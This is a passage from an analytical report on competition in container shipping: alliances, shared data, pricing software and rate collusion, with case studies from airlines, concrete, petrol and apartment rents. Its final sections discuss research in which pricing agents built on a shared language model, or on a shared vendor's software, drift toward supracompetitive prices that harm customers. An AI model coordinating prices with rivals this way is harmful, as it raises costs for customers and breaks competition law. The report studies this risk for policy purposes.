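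A 1 percent rise in concentration went with rates 0.23 percent lower, after adjusting for exports, income in the destination countries, fixed differences between routes and changes common to all routes. This comparison can mislead because rates also affect market shares. When rates rise, alliances can speed up their large fleets and gain share, which would make concentration appear to raise prices. To correct for this, the researchers held every line's market share at its 2015 level and recalculated concentration as lines changed alliances, so that only those changes could affect the measure. With this correction, a 1 percent rise in concentration went with rates 0.35 to 0.46 percent lower.

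The researchers suggest that alliances fill ships better and attract more customers to long-term contracts, which are usually cheaper than spot rates. Two shipping line representatives told them the same about contracts. The researchers also argue that competitors can enter a shipping route more easily than an airline route, where governments restrict who may fly.

The result is credible for differences between routes, but it cannot show how alliances affect rates overall. The method removes anything that moves rates on all nine routes at once, such as fuel prices, so it would also have removed a worldwide increase caused by alliances holding back ships. Much of the variation comes from one event, the 2017 regrouping of four alliances into three, and some comes from takeovers rather than alliances. The researchers also had to assume that partners share all their ships, and they studied only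 routes that start in China.

Overcapacity could also explain the lower rates. The International Transport Forum argues that alliances helped lines buy giant ships they could not have filled alone. It cites MOL and OOCL, members of the same alliance, which each ordered six ships of over 20,000 TEU from the same yard within three weeks in 2015. Ships of more than 17,000 TEU made up about a third of new capacity from 2015 to 2018. Alliances use their biggest ships on the routes where they are strongest, so those routes could have had the largest gluts and the weakest rates. Customers would then have benefited from the lines' mistake rather than from lasting efficiency, and only until the lines stopped ordering.

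The Forum estimated that inflation-adjusted average rates had roughly halved since 1998. It doubted that customers had gained as much as this suggests, because surcharges had multiplied, sailings were less frequent and ships were late more often. An index of rates does not measure what customers lose by waiting an extra week.

Other research on alliances and concentration finds little effect either way. Hirata's *Contestability of Container Liner Shipping Market in Alliance Era* (2017) found no statistically significant link between concentration and rates on six major routes from 2009 to 2011. Wagner, Wilson and Jessup's *Impacts of Ocean Carrier Alliances on U.S. Exports* judged alliances "relatively inconsequential" to rates and service for American exporters. However, the capacity effect is probably least likely to appear in U.S. exports, because ships carry many empty containers from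 the United States back to Asia.

Exporters seem to pay more when fewer lines compete. The International Transport Forum cites research by Hummels and colleagues in which Latin American exporters served by two lines paid 21 percent more than those served by eight. This is only indirect evidence about alliances, because the exporters who paid more had fewer lines to choose from, whereas alliance members still compete with each other for customers. The closest finding about joint schedules comes from aviation, where, according to Douglas, a court found that a scheduling agreement between American Airlines and JetBlue had reduced capacity and harmed competition.

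The Forum also looked for coordination more directly. Maersk and MSC scrapped ships at more similar times after they became partners in 2015, and some shippers suspected lines of holding back empty containers. The Forum called these only "possible indications", which is fair because scrap prices and weak demand can lead two lines to retire ships at the same time without any plan.

### The dispute over pandemic rates

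The average spot price for shipping a 40-foot container rose from about $1,500 in early May 2020 to $11,109 in September 2021, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Fact Finding Investigation 29 Final Report* (2022). Commissioner Rebecca Dye, who led the two-year inquiry, attributed the increase to supply and demand. She found that Americans confined to their homes bought goods instead of services, and demand exceeded what the available ships could carry just as illness and restrictions slowed the ports.

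Dye considered whether the lines had withdrawn ships to raise rates. In early June 2020 the three alliances outlined plans to cancel 126 sailings between Asia and North America and 94 between Asia and Europe, and lines cancelled more than 1,000 voyages worldwide in the first half of the year. The Commission's monitoring data, which its staff check against outside records of schedules and capacity, indicated that port congestion had driven the cuts in service, not a wish to restrict capacity. She also pointed to new lines entering the Pacific and to a growing share for lines outside the alliances in 2021. Both are hard to reconcile with a closed group controlling supply, although rates that high would attract newcomers whatever their cause.

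Researchers at the International Transport Forum read the same events very differently. Merk (2020), in *Recent developments in container shipping and their impacts on ports*, observed that lines were making record profits while carrying less cargo, and wrote that this paradox "was manufactured via joint withdrawal of ship capacity". He and Antonella Teodoro developed the argument in the Forum's *Performance of Maritime Logistics* (2022). The idle share of the world's container fleet peaked at 12 percent in June 2020. Spot rates began to climb that month, yet most of the idle ships did not return until September. In a fully competitive market, they argue, some line would have brought its ships back sooner to win customers.

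Those few months are the best evidence for the capacity effect. Congestion does not explain them well, because waiting times at Los Angeles and Long Beach started to rise only in November 2020, after the idle ships had returned. But a line acting alone might also have waited to bring its ships back. In June 2020 nobody knew whether the recovery would last, and reactivating a ship for a few weeks of cargo could easily lose money. If lines outside the alliances brought their ships back earlier, that would favor joint scheduling over individual caution as the explanation, but the Forum does not make this comparison.

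Its other evidence is more open to dispute. Ships on the main routes from Asia averaged only about 70 percent full in 2021, which suggests that space was available, but that average can include completely full ships in the busiest weeks. Rates to Europe also soared, although demand in Europe was flat and ports there had little congestion. The Forum's own explanation is that lines moved ships from Europe to the more profitable Pacific, which a single line with no partners would also have done.

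The International Transport Forum also found that ship capacity grew too slowly between 2017 and 2020. It grew by 2.3 percent a year while demand grew by 3.5 percent, leaving a cumulative gap of about 3.6 percent. The slowdown began around the time the industry consolidated into three alliances. It also followed years of overcapacity and the 2016 bankruptcy of the Korean line Hanjin, which would have discouraged anyone from ordering ships.

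The two sides even disagree on how concentrated the market was. Dye attributed concentration to mergers, not to agreements between shipping lines. Merk and Teodoro used a modified index that counts jointly run services as links between competitors. On the route between northern Europe and the American east coast, the modified index was about 2,500 points, compared with about 1,500 for the ordinary index. The modified index comes from research on investors who own shares in competing companies. Applying it to shared ships assumes that sharing weakens competition to some degree, so a high score cannot be used to prove that assumption.

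Both accounts can be partly right. In the example, if the three separate lines have no extra ships, a demand surge of 30 units raises the price from 60 to 90. With the smaller joint schedule of 80 units, the price reaches 100, so most of the increase comes from the surge and the rest from joint planning. These proportions depend on the chosen numbers, but the same logic makes it unlikely that alliances caused most of a sevenfold rise. The European Commission had also found no evidence by early 2022 that alliances had colluded to raise rates. It is quite possible that alliances had a smaller effect on top of the surge, but neither inquiry measured it.

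From May 2022, the Federal Maritime Commission required shipping alliances and their members to supply more detailed data on prices and capacity. Its staff also began collecting more detail on why sailings were cancelled. The International Transport Forum wanted governments to limit joint capacity management itself, for example by making alliances get consent before they withdraw ships together.

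### After the pandemic

The lines' conduct since then suggests that their control over capacity is limited. They earned more than $400 billion from 2020 to 2023, according to figures from the analyst John McCown that S&P Global published, and they spent some of it on new ships. Alliance partners plan sailings together but order many of their ships separately, so each still has an incentive to expand. For September and October 2025, lines planned to cancel only 29 sailings between Asia and northern Europe, compared with 64 a year earlier, as the Journal of Commerce (2025) reported. Spot rates had been falling steeply since mid-July, so alliances that could hold rates up at will would have had good reason to cancel more.

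By spring 2026 rates were higher again. The freight forwarder NTG's *Ocean freight market* (2026) credits blank sailings with helping to prevent sharp declines. Ships were also still sailing around Africa to avoid the Suez Canal, which ties up capacity too, so the higher rates cannot be attributed to the cancellations alone.

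## How shared data makes collusion easier to sustain

Alliance partners with a joint schedule can still undercut each other. To keep rates high without an agreement on price, lines have to arrive at the same high rate and notice when one of them departs from it. Shared data can help with both. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007) treat the two separately in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*. Firms that have not yet found a common price benefit most from learning each other's plans, while firms that have found one need records of what the others did.

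### How long undercutting stays hidden

In the earlier example, two lines each earn 15 a week at the high rate and 10 if they compete, and a line that undercuts earns 22 until its rival finds out. If that takes k weeks, staying high pays if

15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + 10δ^k / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ^k, and so

δ ≥ (7/12)^(1/k)

This rule gives the earlier thresholds of 0.58 for a one-week delay and 0.87 for four weeks. Overgaard and Møllgaard derive the same formula for any set of profits.

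At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, the weekly discount factor is about 0.998, and a line that patient would keep its rate high even if it could undercut in secret for five years. Delays in detection matter more when the lines doubt that the high rate will last. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that something else, such as a new competitor, ends it. The effective discount factor is then about 0.95, and the high rate holds only if undercutting is detected within ten weeks. In an unstable market, a platform that shortens the delay from a quarter to a week could therefore make the high rate sustainable.

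A rival may also never notice a price cut. If it has a probability p of detecting a one-week cut and never punishes a cut it misses, the threshold is 7 / (7 + 5p), where 7 is the extra profit from cheating for a week and 5 is the weekly loss under punishment. The threshold is 0.74 when p is 0.5 and 0.93 when p is 0.1.

### Announcing plans

The most detailed account of rivals using a shared data system to find a common price comes from the U.S. airline industry. Airlines owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which collected fares from almost every domestic airline and sent them to the other airlines and to the reservation systems travel agents used. An airline could attach footnote codes to a fare, along with the dates when its sale would begin and end.

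The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes how, in the government's view, eight airlines negotiated through these fields. One airline would file a higher fare to go on sale some weeks later. Nobody could buy at that fare yet, so the airline lost no customers by proposing it. Rivals filed the same increase if they agreed and a different one if they did not. The airlines kept postponing the date until they had all filed the same increase for the same day. A Continental employee said they could delay the new fares "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

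The footnote codes let an airline link fares on different routes and show which rival it was punishing and why. In April 1989 American offered a discount on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended it to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but with an end date only days away. It also filed the same fares, with the same code and end date, between Delta's hubs in Dallas and Atlanta. A Delta employee noted the "obvious retaliation". Delta then limited its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares. Many travellers then paid as much as $138 more for a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

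The Department of Justice counted more than fifty such agreements. Its economist estimated that one of them had cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it affected. The airlines settled without a trial, so no court tested these claims, though the employees' notes make the general picture hard to dismiss. The department also alleged that the system helped airlines coordinate fares even when they had not reached an agreement, a broader charge that is closer to tacit collusion.

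The dates were wrong 54 percent of the time, so the airlines could hardly argue that listing them served passengers. The settlement banned advance sale dates for ten years and allowed end dates mainly for fares that an airline advertised to the public. ATP also had to stop showing airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems. Airlines could still see each other's current fares.

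From 2009 to 2015, container lines announced "general rate increases" on routes from Asia to Europe. They made these announcements in 7 to 12 rounds a year, usually three to five weeks ahead. The European Commission's *Case AT.39850 Container Shipping* (2016) reproduces the announcements from one round in 2012. On 26 September, OOCL and UASC announced increases of $525 and $505 per TEU from 1 November. Over the next month, twelve other lines announced increases of $500 to $550 for the same day, and the last five all chose $500.

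The European Commission was concerned that a shipping line could announce a price increase to test whether rivals would follow before it risked losing customers. Lines sometimes postponed or changed their increases, possibly to match the others. Customers learned little from the announcements because they gave only the size of the increase, not the full price.

In those seven years no line announced a decrease, although rates were generally low and often falling. The lines were therefore probably not mainly trying to keep customers informed. Many of the increases also did not last. The Commission never measured whether rates would have been lower without them, and it did not need to, because EU law can prohibit an exchange of pricing plans without proof of its effect.

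Fourteen lines ended the case by offering commitments, which the European Commission (2016) accepted without finding an infringement. The lines promised to stop the announcements and to include at least five main elements of the total price in any figures they published (Recycling Today). The commitments bound them for three years from 7 December 2016 (HeavyLift PFI, 2016).

The airlines and the shipping lines could both withdraw a proposed price without penalty. If a line had to honour any price it announced, it would lose customers when its rivals ignored the proposal. A shared shipping platform with a field for "planned rate, valid from" would let lines use the airlines' method again unless the rate was binding. The airlines filed changes about once a day and sometimes took weeks to settle on a fare, but software agents could exchange the same number of proposals within an hour.

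### Publishing past prices

Shared price data can help sellers even when it is months old. In October 1993 Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices builders actually paid for ready-mixed concrete. Producers published list prices but gave secret discounts, typically of a quarter or more, and the authority hoped builders would shop around if they knew about the discounts. It collected invoices from 18 plants and published each plant's prices about three months later. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent in less than a year, while annual inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

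The first figures came out on 8 April 1994. Between April and July, four plants around Aarhus, Denmark, raised their prices by 20 to 25 percent. Their prices had previously differed from the local average by up to 30 percent. By July, the largest discounts had disappeared and the plants' prices were within about 2 to 4 percent of the average.

Higher demand does not explain much of this. Concrete output grew by almost 20 percent in 1994, but plants had plenty of spare capacity. They had used only about 41 percent of their capacity in 1987, when output was over 50 percent higher than in 1994. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell.

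Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 or from places where the authority published none, so they could not estimate what would have happened without publication. But the regional pattern supports their explanation. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much.

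Prices could also have risen without collusion. Once builders can see each other's discounts, a producer that gives one customer a discount may have to give it to everyone, which makes discounts more expensive. Either way, the policy backfired, and the authority ended it in 1996.

The producers' trade association did not provide this service itself. The economists suggest that a producer that gives secret discounts would also have a reason to misreport them to the association. The authority avoided this problem by collecting invoices. A platform that takes rates directly from each shipping line's booking system would avoid it too, which makes automatic data feeds more useful for policing a high price than the surveys trade associations used to run.

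How long data stay useful depends on how often prices change. A three-month-old invoice can still reveal a standing discount to a builder or the rate in a shipper's annual contract, but it is little help in detecting that a shipping line cut its spot rate last week.

One firm's price cut is harder to detect from an average when there are more firms. If one line cuts its rate by $300, the average for the route falls by $100 when three equal lines serve it but by only $30 when ten do, and a $30 drop is easy to mistake for ordinary fluctuation. If the data identify each line, the others can also aim their retaliation at the one that undercut them, as American did with Delta. Otherwise they would have to lower rates for everyone, which costs them more and punishes lines that kept their rates high.

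### When customers see the prices too

Publishing prices to customers as well as rivals affects collusion in two opposite ways. A line that undercuts wins more business, because more shippers notice. But competition also becomes fiercer, so lines lose more if collusion breaks down. Suppose that undercutting in the example now earns 26 instead of 22. If competitive profit falls from 10 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.58 to (26 − 15)/(26 − 9), or 0.65, and collusion becomes harder. If competitive profit falls to 6, the threshold is (26 − 15)/(26 − 6), or 0.55, and collusion becomes slightly easier.

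The effect therefore depends largely on whether customers use the data. In 2012 Chile required petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The government added regions in stages between March and July, and *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) compares stations already on the website with those still to join. Margins rose by about 9 percent on average. They rose least where drivers often looked up prices on a smartphone app, and fell in some of those places. These areas were also richer, so poorer drivers bore more of the cost.

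Luco had much better comparisons than the economists in the Danish case, but they became weaker as more regions joined. From July onwards, every region was on the website, so no unaffected stations were left. The six cities he studied also had only four different starting dates, which makes it harder to rule out other regional changes. He used statistical methods designed for such small numbers.

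Disclosure has also lowered prices. Luco cites research on Italian motorways, where signs cut margins by 20 percent by showing drivers the prices at nearby stations without their having to search. Another study he cites found that stations in Perth, Australia, which had to notify the authorities of the next day's prices, took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate effectively. An evaluation after two or three years would have missed this. Pricing agents that can run far more experiments than station managers might learn much faster.

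In another Australian case, five large petrol retailers shared prices through a system that customers could not see. They sent each station's price to a company called Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes and could look up all the others' prices. Australia's competition regulator took them to court in 2014, alleging that a retailer could propose an increase, watch how the others reacted and quickly withdraw it if they did not follow. The settlement led one retailer to leave the platform, but Informed Sources kept collecting that retailer's prices by hand for the other four.

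*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that margins rose by about half after one retailer left the price-sharing platform. They increased by 5.9 cents a litre at that retailer and by 3.4 cents at the others. The retailer that left could no longer follow its rivals closely, so it changed its prices less often. Its rivals knew it would be slow to respond, and they could raise their prices while remaining cheaper than it was. The retailer that left lost a third of its market share, but its profits rose slightly.

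Two of the economists had worked for the regulator on the case, and another had worked for one of the retailers. They compared a platform with five members to the same platform with four, so they could not determine what prices would have been if nobody had shared data. Their results do show that removing one firm's access may do more harm than good if its rivals can still watch it. The same could happen if one shipping line left a data pool while the others continued to track its rates.

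### What a schedule gives away

Shipping lines in an alliance can learn a good deal about each other's prices without exchanging them. Suppose two lines share a ship and each normally loads 800 containers. One week the first line loads only 700. If the shared system shows that its partner also loaded 700, demand was probably weak. If the partner loaded 900, it has probably taken 100 containers from the first line, most likely by offering a lower rate. Seeing the partner's volume removes much of the uncertainty that otherwise forces lines to start a price war whenever their sales fall.

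Other routine data point to what a partner will do next. A line that releases 200 slots shortly before departure has failed to sell them and may have been about to discount them. A line that asks for more slots has won more cargo than it expected. If a partner cancels its calls at a port next month, it will have less space to sell there and little reason to cut its rate, so the others can raise theirs with less risk.

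These signals are ambiguous. The partner that loaded 900 containers might have offered better service or signed a large new customer, in which case retaliating would start a needless price war. More detailed data would make such mistakes less common. For example, if the partner gained cargo from only one port, in the same week that one large customer stopped booking with the first line, the explanation is much clearer.

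A pricing agent could learn these patterns without anyone intending it to. Its designers might give it the partners' load figures only to improve its forecasts of the line's own bookings. If a jump in a partner's load usually comes before a loss of customers, the agent may learn to respond to that jump with a lower rate. The partner's agent would then learn that undercutting quickly provokes a rate cut. There is no public record of shipping lines using partners' data this way.

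The OCEAN Alliance contract lets members exchange market shares and expected ship use, but not rates. Ji describes alliances as tools for gathering confidential information about companies that are both partners and rivals. ATP's members, by contrast, could see each other's fares, but the system held no data on how many seats were available. In *Logistics*, a law firm's note on joint projects in the sector, Desai (2026) warns that regulators treat exchanges about capacity as a red flag, just as they do exchanges about prices.

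### Shipping's data systems and the case for sharing

Container Trades Statistics, a company, collects figures from shipping lines and publishes monthly cargo volumes and a price index for trade between different parts of the world. The figures describe the past and combine many lines, so they cannot reveal one line's discount to one customer. But a line can use the total volume to work out its own share. If its cargo falls by 10 percent while the total stays the same, it knows that rivals have taken business from it, though not which ones.

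The US Department of Transportation launched Freight Logistics Optimization Works (FLOW) in 2022, after the pandemic congested ports. Importers supply data on goods they have ordered, and shipping lines, terminals and inland carriers supply data on their capacity and traffic. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics combines the data and returns totals to the participants. The data is forward-looking, which makes it more sensitive than a record of past trade, but it mainly covers cargo movements rather than prices. Having a public agency hold individual companies' data is also safer than having the shipping lines own the system, as the airlines owned ATP.

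Blue Visby gives ships that would otherwise hurry to a port and wait at anchor a later arrival time, so they can slow down without losing their place in the queue. The fuel a ship burns on a voyage grows roughly with the square of its speed, so slowing by 10 percent cuts fuel use by about 19 percent. The system is aimed mostly at bulk carriers and tankers, which often sail for a single customer, so its data would reveal less about rates than a container alliance's would. The system needs data on when many ships will arrive, but it only has to send each captain the arrival time for their own ship.

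Lines also use shared data to plan better and to compare their performance with the industry's. Overgaard and Møllgaard point out that industry averages are enough for that comparison, so lines do not need figures for each competitor. Shared data can also help new competitors by showing them where profits are high, but only if outsiders can see it. A pool that only existing lines can use lets them watch each other while keeping that information from the companies most likely to challenge them.

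Ports have a strong case for detailed and current data. A terminal has to know when a ship will arrive and how many containers it will unload in order to assign cranes and trucks. It does not need to know which of the lines sharing the ship sold the space, or to pass one line's figures to another. The lines need more data than the terminal because they have to divide the ship's slots and settle the bill. As with P3, removing names would hide little among two or three partners, so some of the risk is unavoidable when lines share ships.

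## When rivals use the same pricing tool or the same AI model

Lines that pool data still decide separately what to charge. If they also take their prices from the same software, one program advises several rivals at once. The vendor may pool its clients' private data, so one line's bookings affect the rate the vendor recommends to another. It may instead sell every client the same program but run each copy on that client's own data. Or rivals may each consult the same large language model, whose provider may not know that they compete.

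Pooling rivals' data affects prices even if the vendor never shows one client another's figures. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, compares a shared vendor that may use rivals' data with one that may not. When the vendor pools data, a seller's price responds to sudden changes in its rivals' demand as well as its own, and rivals' prices move together more closely. For instance, if a competitor's ships are filling up, the program can raise a line's rate before the competitor raises its own. Pooling also matters in court. According to Holland & Knight (2026), an appeals court in the litigation over Cendyn's hotel-pricing software pointed to allegations that the recommendations drew on each hotel's non-public prices and occupancy.

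### What a pricing vendor maximises

A vendor of pricing software wants to earn more from licences, whereas a shipping line that writes its own wants to earn more from cargo. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), University of Pennsylvania economist Harrington models the effects of this difference. The model assumes that the vendor charges a fixed fee and can track changes in demand that its clients cannot. In the model, the vendor does not soften competition, even though it knows that its program will often compete against itself and that softer competition could make the program worth more to clients.

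The equations in a later version with many firms, Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, make the reason easy to see with numbers. Suppose many lines serve a route, each with a unit cost of 20. Each sells

a − 2 × its own price + the average price of the others

where a is 80 in weak weeks and 140 in strong ones. Lines without software cannot tell the weeks apart and always quote the same price.

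| | No software | Each line's own software | Vendor, lines adopt separately | Vendor, lines adopt by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price in weak weeks | 50 | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| Price in strong weeks | 50 | 60 | 65 | 80 |
| Average price | 50 | 50 | 50 | 65 |
| Average weekly profit per line | 1,800 | 2,000 | 2,025 | 2,250 |

The prices in the last column are the most profitable for the lines as a group, but a vendor could not sell that program to one line at a time. A line that turned it down could quote a steady 53.75, undercut the others and earn about 2,278, which is more than the 2,250 it would earn as a client. A line will pay at most the difference between its profit with the program and its profit without it, and high prices raise both profits. With the program in the third column, a client earns 2,025 and a line without it earns 1,800, so the vendor can charge up to 225.

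The vendor therefore keeps the average price the same and widens the price gap between weak and strong weeks. This still hurts customers, because they buy more in strong weeks, when the price is higher. Their average payment per unit rises from 53.33 with the lines' own software to 53.75 with the vendor's. Harrington finds that customers lose and the industry gains, and that the effect grows as the products become more alike. In this model, a vendor's design can raise prices without an agreement, but only when demand is strong.

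In a strong week, each client would gain by ignoring the program's advice and quoting a little less than 65. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, let clients do this and let the vendor refuse future service to those who do. The threat works better on patient clients, so the vendor can make their prices vary more, but the average price still does not rise.

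If the lines agree that either all or none of them will adopt the program, each compares the 2,250 it would earn if all adopted with the 1,800 it would earn if nobody had software. The vendor can then charge up to 450, twice as much as before, so it has a strong motive to get the lines to adopt together. Harrington describes how it could do this without explicit talk of collusion, either by supplying the program only once enough rivals have signed up or by lowering everyone's fee as more of them join.

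Harrington (2026), in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, points out that a vendor is also well placed to enforce an agreement. It receives each client's actual prices and can quickly see who has departed from its advice. The better the program, the more a client loses by leaving. If demand in the example swung by 40 in each direction instead of 30, a client in the cartel would earn 2,425, while a line that left would still earn only 2,278. Evidence that a program is useful is therefore a poor defence against the charge that it supports a cartel.

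These results depend on the vendor charging a fixed fee. Harrington rules out fees tied to clients' profits because they would turn the vendor into a cartel manager. A commission on revenue could have a similar effect. In the example, the lines' combined revenue is highest at an average price of 55, so a vendor paid on commission would prefer 55 to 50 if it could get clients to comply. Harrington accepts in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' support or knowledge.

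### How to tell a lawful product from a collusive one

Harrington proposes tracking the average price clients charge as more rivals adopt the program. If rivals adopt it separately, that average stays at 50 in the example no matter how many adopt, and lines without the program charge the same on average. If they adopt it by agreement, clients charge about 55 on average when half the lines have joined, while the rest charge about 51. When all the lines have joined, the average is 65. The vendor raises the price as more lines join because fewer outsiders are left to undercut the group.

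The test requires data from both weak and strong periods. Even without an agreement, as adoption goes from half the lines to all of them, the strong-week price rises from 60 to 65 and the weak-week price falls from 40 to 35. A study covering only boom years could mistake the increase for collusion. The test could also mislead if the program spread fastest where costs were rising anyway. Harrington disclosed that a defendant in the hotel litigation hired him after he had begun the study, but the test could help either side, and he derives it from stated assumptions.

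### Rents in American apartment buildings

The best evidence from a real market comes from apartment rentals, where landlords have used pricing software since about 2005. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) studied rents and occupancy in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. No list of software users existed, so they assembled one from archived industry surveys, press releases and the social media profiles of management companies. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used pricing software. Most of those buildings used either RealPage's YieldStar or a rival product, LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

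The researchers first compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings in the same city that did not. Between 2008 and 2010, during the recession, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments than non-users. From 2014 to 2016, as the economy recovered, they charged higher rents and filled fewer. This supports the vendors' explanation that the software helps landlords respond to demand, because collusion alone would not have led users to cut rents below their neighbours' in a recession.

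But the software could do both. If it only made rents more responsive, rents and occupancy should rise or fall together as more nearby buildings adopt it. Instead, where more neighbours used the same product, users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. In Harrington's test, this pattern is a sign of an agreement, but Calder-Wang and Kim do not conclude that there was one, because shared cost increases could also produce it.

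They therefore estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and worked out what each landlord would charge to maximise either its own profit or the joint profit of everyone using the same product. Before RealPage bought LRO, the joint-profit model fitted the data significantly better for the users of each product. The estimated difference in rent was $25 a month per apartment in 2019. The researchers apply this to 4.2 million apartments and put the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although multiplying the two figures gives about $1.3 billion a year.

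A test of this kind shows only which of two models fits better, and the better one may still be wrong. The researchers did not have the software, so they could not see how it arrived at its prices. Landlords might also have changed their prices because pooled data told them more about the market, even if each was still maximising its own profit. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate that effect from collusion. The apartment study is good evidence that common software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that there was an agreement.

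The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to separate the cost of coordination from any efficiency gains. It estimated that cost at $70 a month per apartment, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to a housing charity's summary, NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. The council took two figures from an earlier version of the apartment study. A building that raises its rent by 1 percent on its own loses about 4.8 percent of its demand, but if all buildings do so, they lose only about 1.9 percent. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) describes a sliding scale between the two, based on the share of apartments that use the software. The council's estimate assumes that users coordinate, whereas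 Calder-Wang and Kim tested whether they do, so their $25 is the better-supported figure.

Full buildings could help explain why the estimate is not larger. A PYMNTS article draws on work by the economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, who point out that a nearly full building cannot take many tenants from a rival that raises its rent. Its landlord therefore has little competition to suppress, so coordinating adds less. The article also gives an innocent reason for some empty apartments: a landlord who expects demand to rise may keep one vacant to let it for more later. Both points apply to ships, though a shipping line can hold a slot back only until the ship sails.

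### When rivals ask the same language model

Separate agents built on one language model might raise prices without a pricing vendor. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) model two sellers who ask the same language model in each round whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its answer. In their main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller therefore earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

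The model's propensity, θ, is the probability that it favours high prices in a given round. The favoured price is the same for both sellers, but they cannot see which it is. Output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that an answer matches that preference, and it runs from 0.5, where answers are random, to 1. Fidelity tends to rise when businesses reduce the randomness of a model's output to get consistent prices, and it falls when sellers often override the advice.

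From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. If sellers advised to charge the high price earned more than those advised to charge the low price, θ rises. Otherwise it falls. Suppose θ starts at 0.5. With fidelity of 0.85, sellers advised to charge the high price earn 2.62 on average and the others earn 2.38, so θ rises. With fidelity of 0.7, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, so θ falls. The high price does better when fidelity is high because a seller who gets that advice usually faces a rival who got it too.

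The critical level of fidelity is

ρ = (1 + √((2 − r) / r)) / 2

where 2r is what each seller earns when both charge the high price. Here r is 1.5 and the critical level is about 0.789. Below it, the model always ends up recommending low prices. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With fidelity of 0.85, θ falls to zero if it starts below 0.154 and otherwise tends towards 0.846. At that point each seller charges the high price about 74 percent of the time, and the profit gain index is also about 0.74. The occasional low prices would make the pattern harder for an investigator to recognise. With perfect fidelity, both sellers end up charging the high price all the time.

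Chance matters more when the provider retrains on small batches of data. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size, starting from a θ of 0.5 and fidelity of 0.85. Prices ended up high in 15 percent of the simulations when the provider retrained after every round, and in all of them when it retrained every 64 rounds. Cao and Hu expect real batches to be large because providers usually release major updates every 6 to 12 months.

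The result depends on a mistake in how the model learns. The model compares sellers who received different advice, but their rivals usually received different advice too. The provider would find that the low price always earned more if it sometimes changed one seller's advice at random without changing the other's. Neither seller punishes the other, so this is not collusion in the narrower sense. The paper's June 2026 revision is more accurately titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*.

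The theory also assumes that the model favours the same price for both sellers in every round. If it chose separately for each, high-price advice to one seller would no longer be a sign that its rival was also pricing high, and θ would fall to zero. Two shipping lines' agents would send the model different costs, bookings and instructions, so the answers they received would probably be less closely linked than the theory assumes. Cao and Hu acknowledge that they leave out such context and consider only two sellers.

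The retraining step is the least realistic part of the theory. A provider would have to learn which rates the lines charged and how profitable they were, and this information would have to noticeably influence a model trained on vast amounts of other text. The data-sharing policies that Cao and Hu cite cover mostly consumer accounts and one optional programme for developers. A specialist vendor that retrained a freight-pricing model on its clients' results would fit the theory much better than a general chatbot.

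A shared model can weaken competition between rivals even if nobody retrains it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) considers firms whose predictions about customers share the same errors. If two shipping lines use different models and one line wrongly predicts that a shipper will pay a high rate, the other may still offer a low one. If they use the same model, both are likely to make the same mistake.

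Using different providers should help, and the revised version of Cao and Hu's paper lists this among the changes that push prices back towards competition. However, the models would have to differ in ways that discourage collusion. Providers often train smaller models to imitate competitors' leading ones, and they use much of the same public text. In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a difference in model size alone did little to deter collusion.

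### Whether competing hubs would align

Ezrachi and Stucke (2024), in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, argue that tacit collusion can arise even when several competing vendors, rather than one, serve a market. When hundreds of landlords hand their pricing to a few vendors, they argue, a market with too many sellers for tacit collusion becomes one with only a few decision-makers. The vendors can then watch and follow each other's prices, as a handful of petrol stations might. The paper's main example is RealPage and its competitor Yardi.

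The earlier formula partly supports this argument, since the threshold discount factor falls from 0.9 with ten sellers of identical products to 0.5 with two hubs that each price for five of them. Patient firms would meet either threshold, so the hubs probably benefit more from having only one rival to monitor. But the argument assumes that each hub already maximises its clients' joint profit. In Harrington's model, a vendor that sells to clients one at a time does not maximise their joint profit, so it has no high average price to protect. A hub could also attract clients by helping them undercut the other hub's clients.

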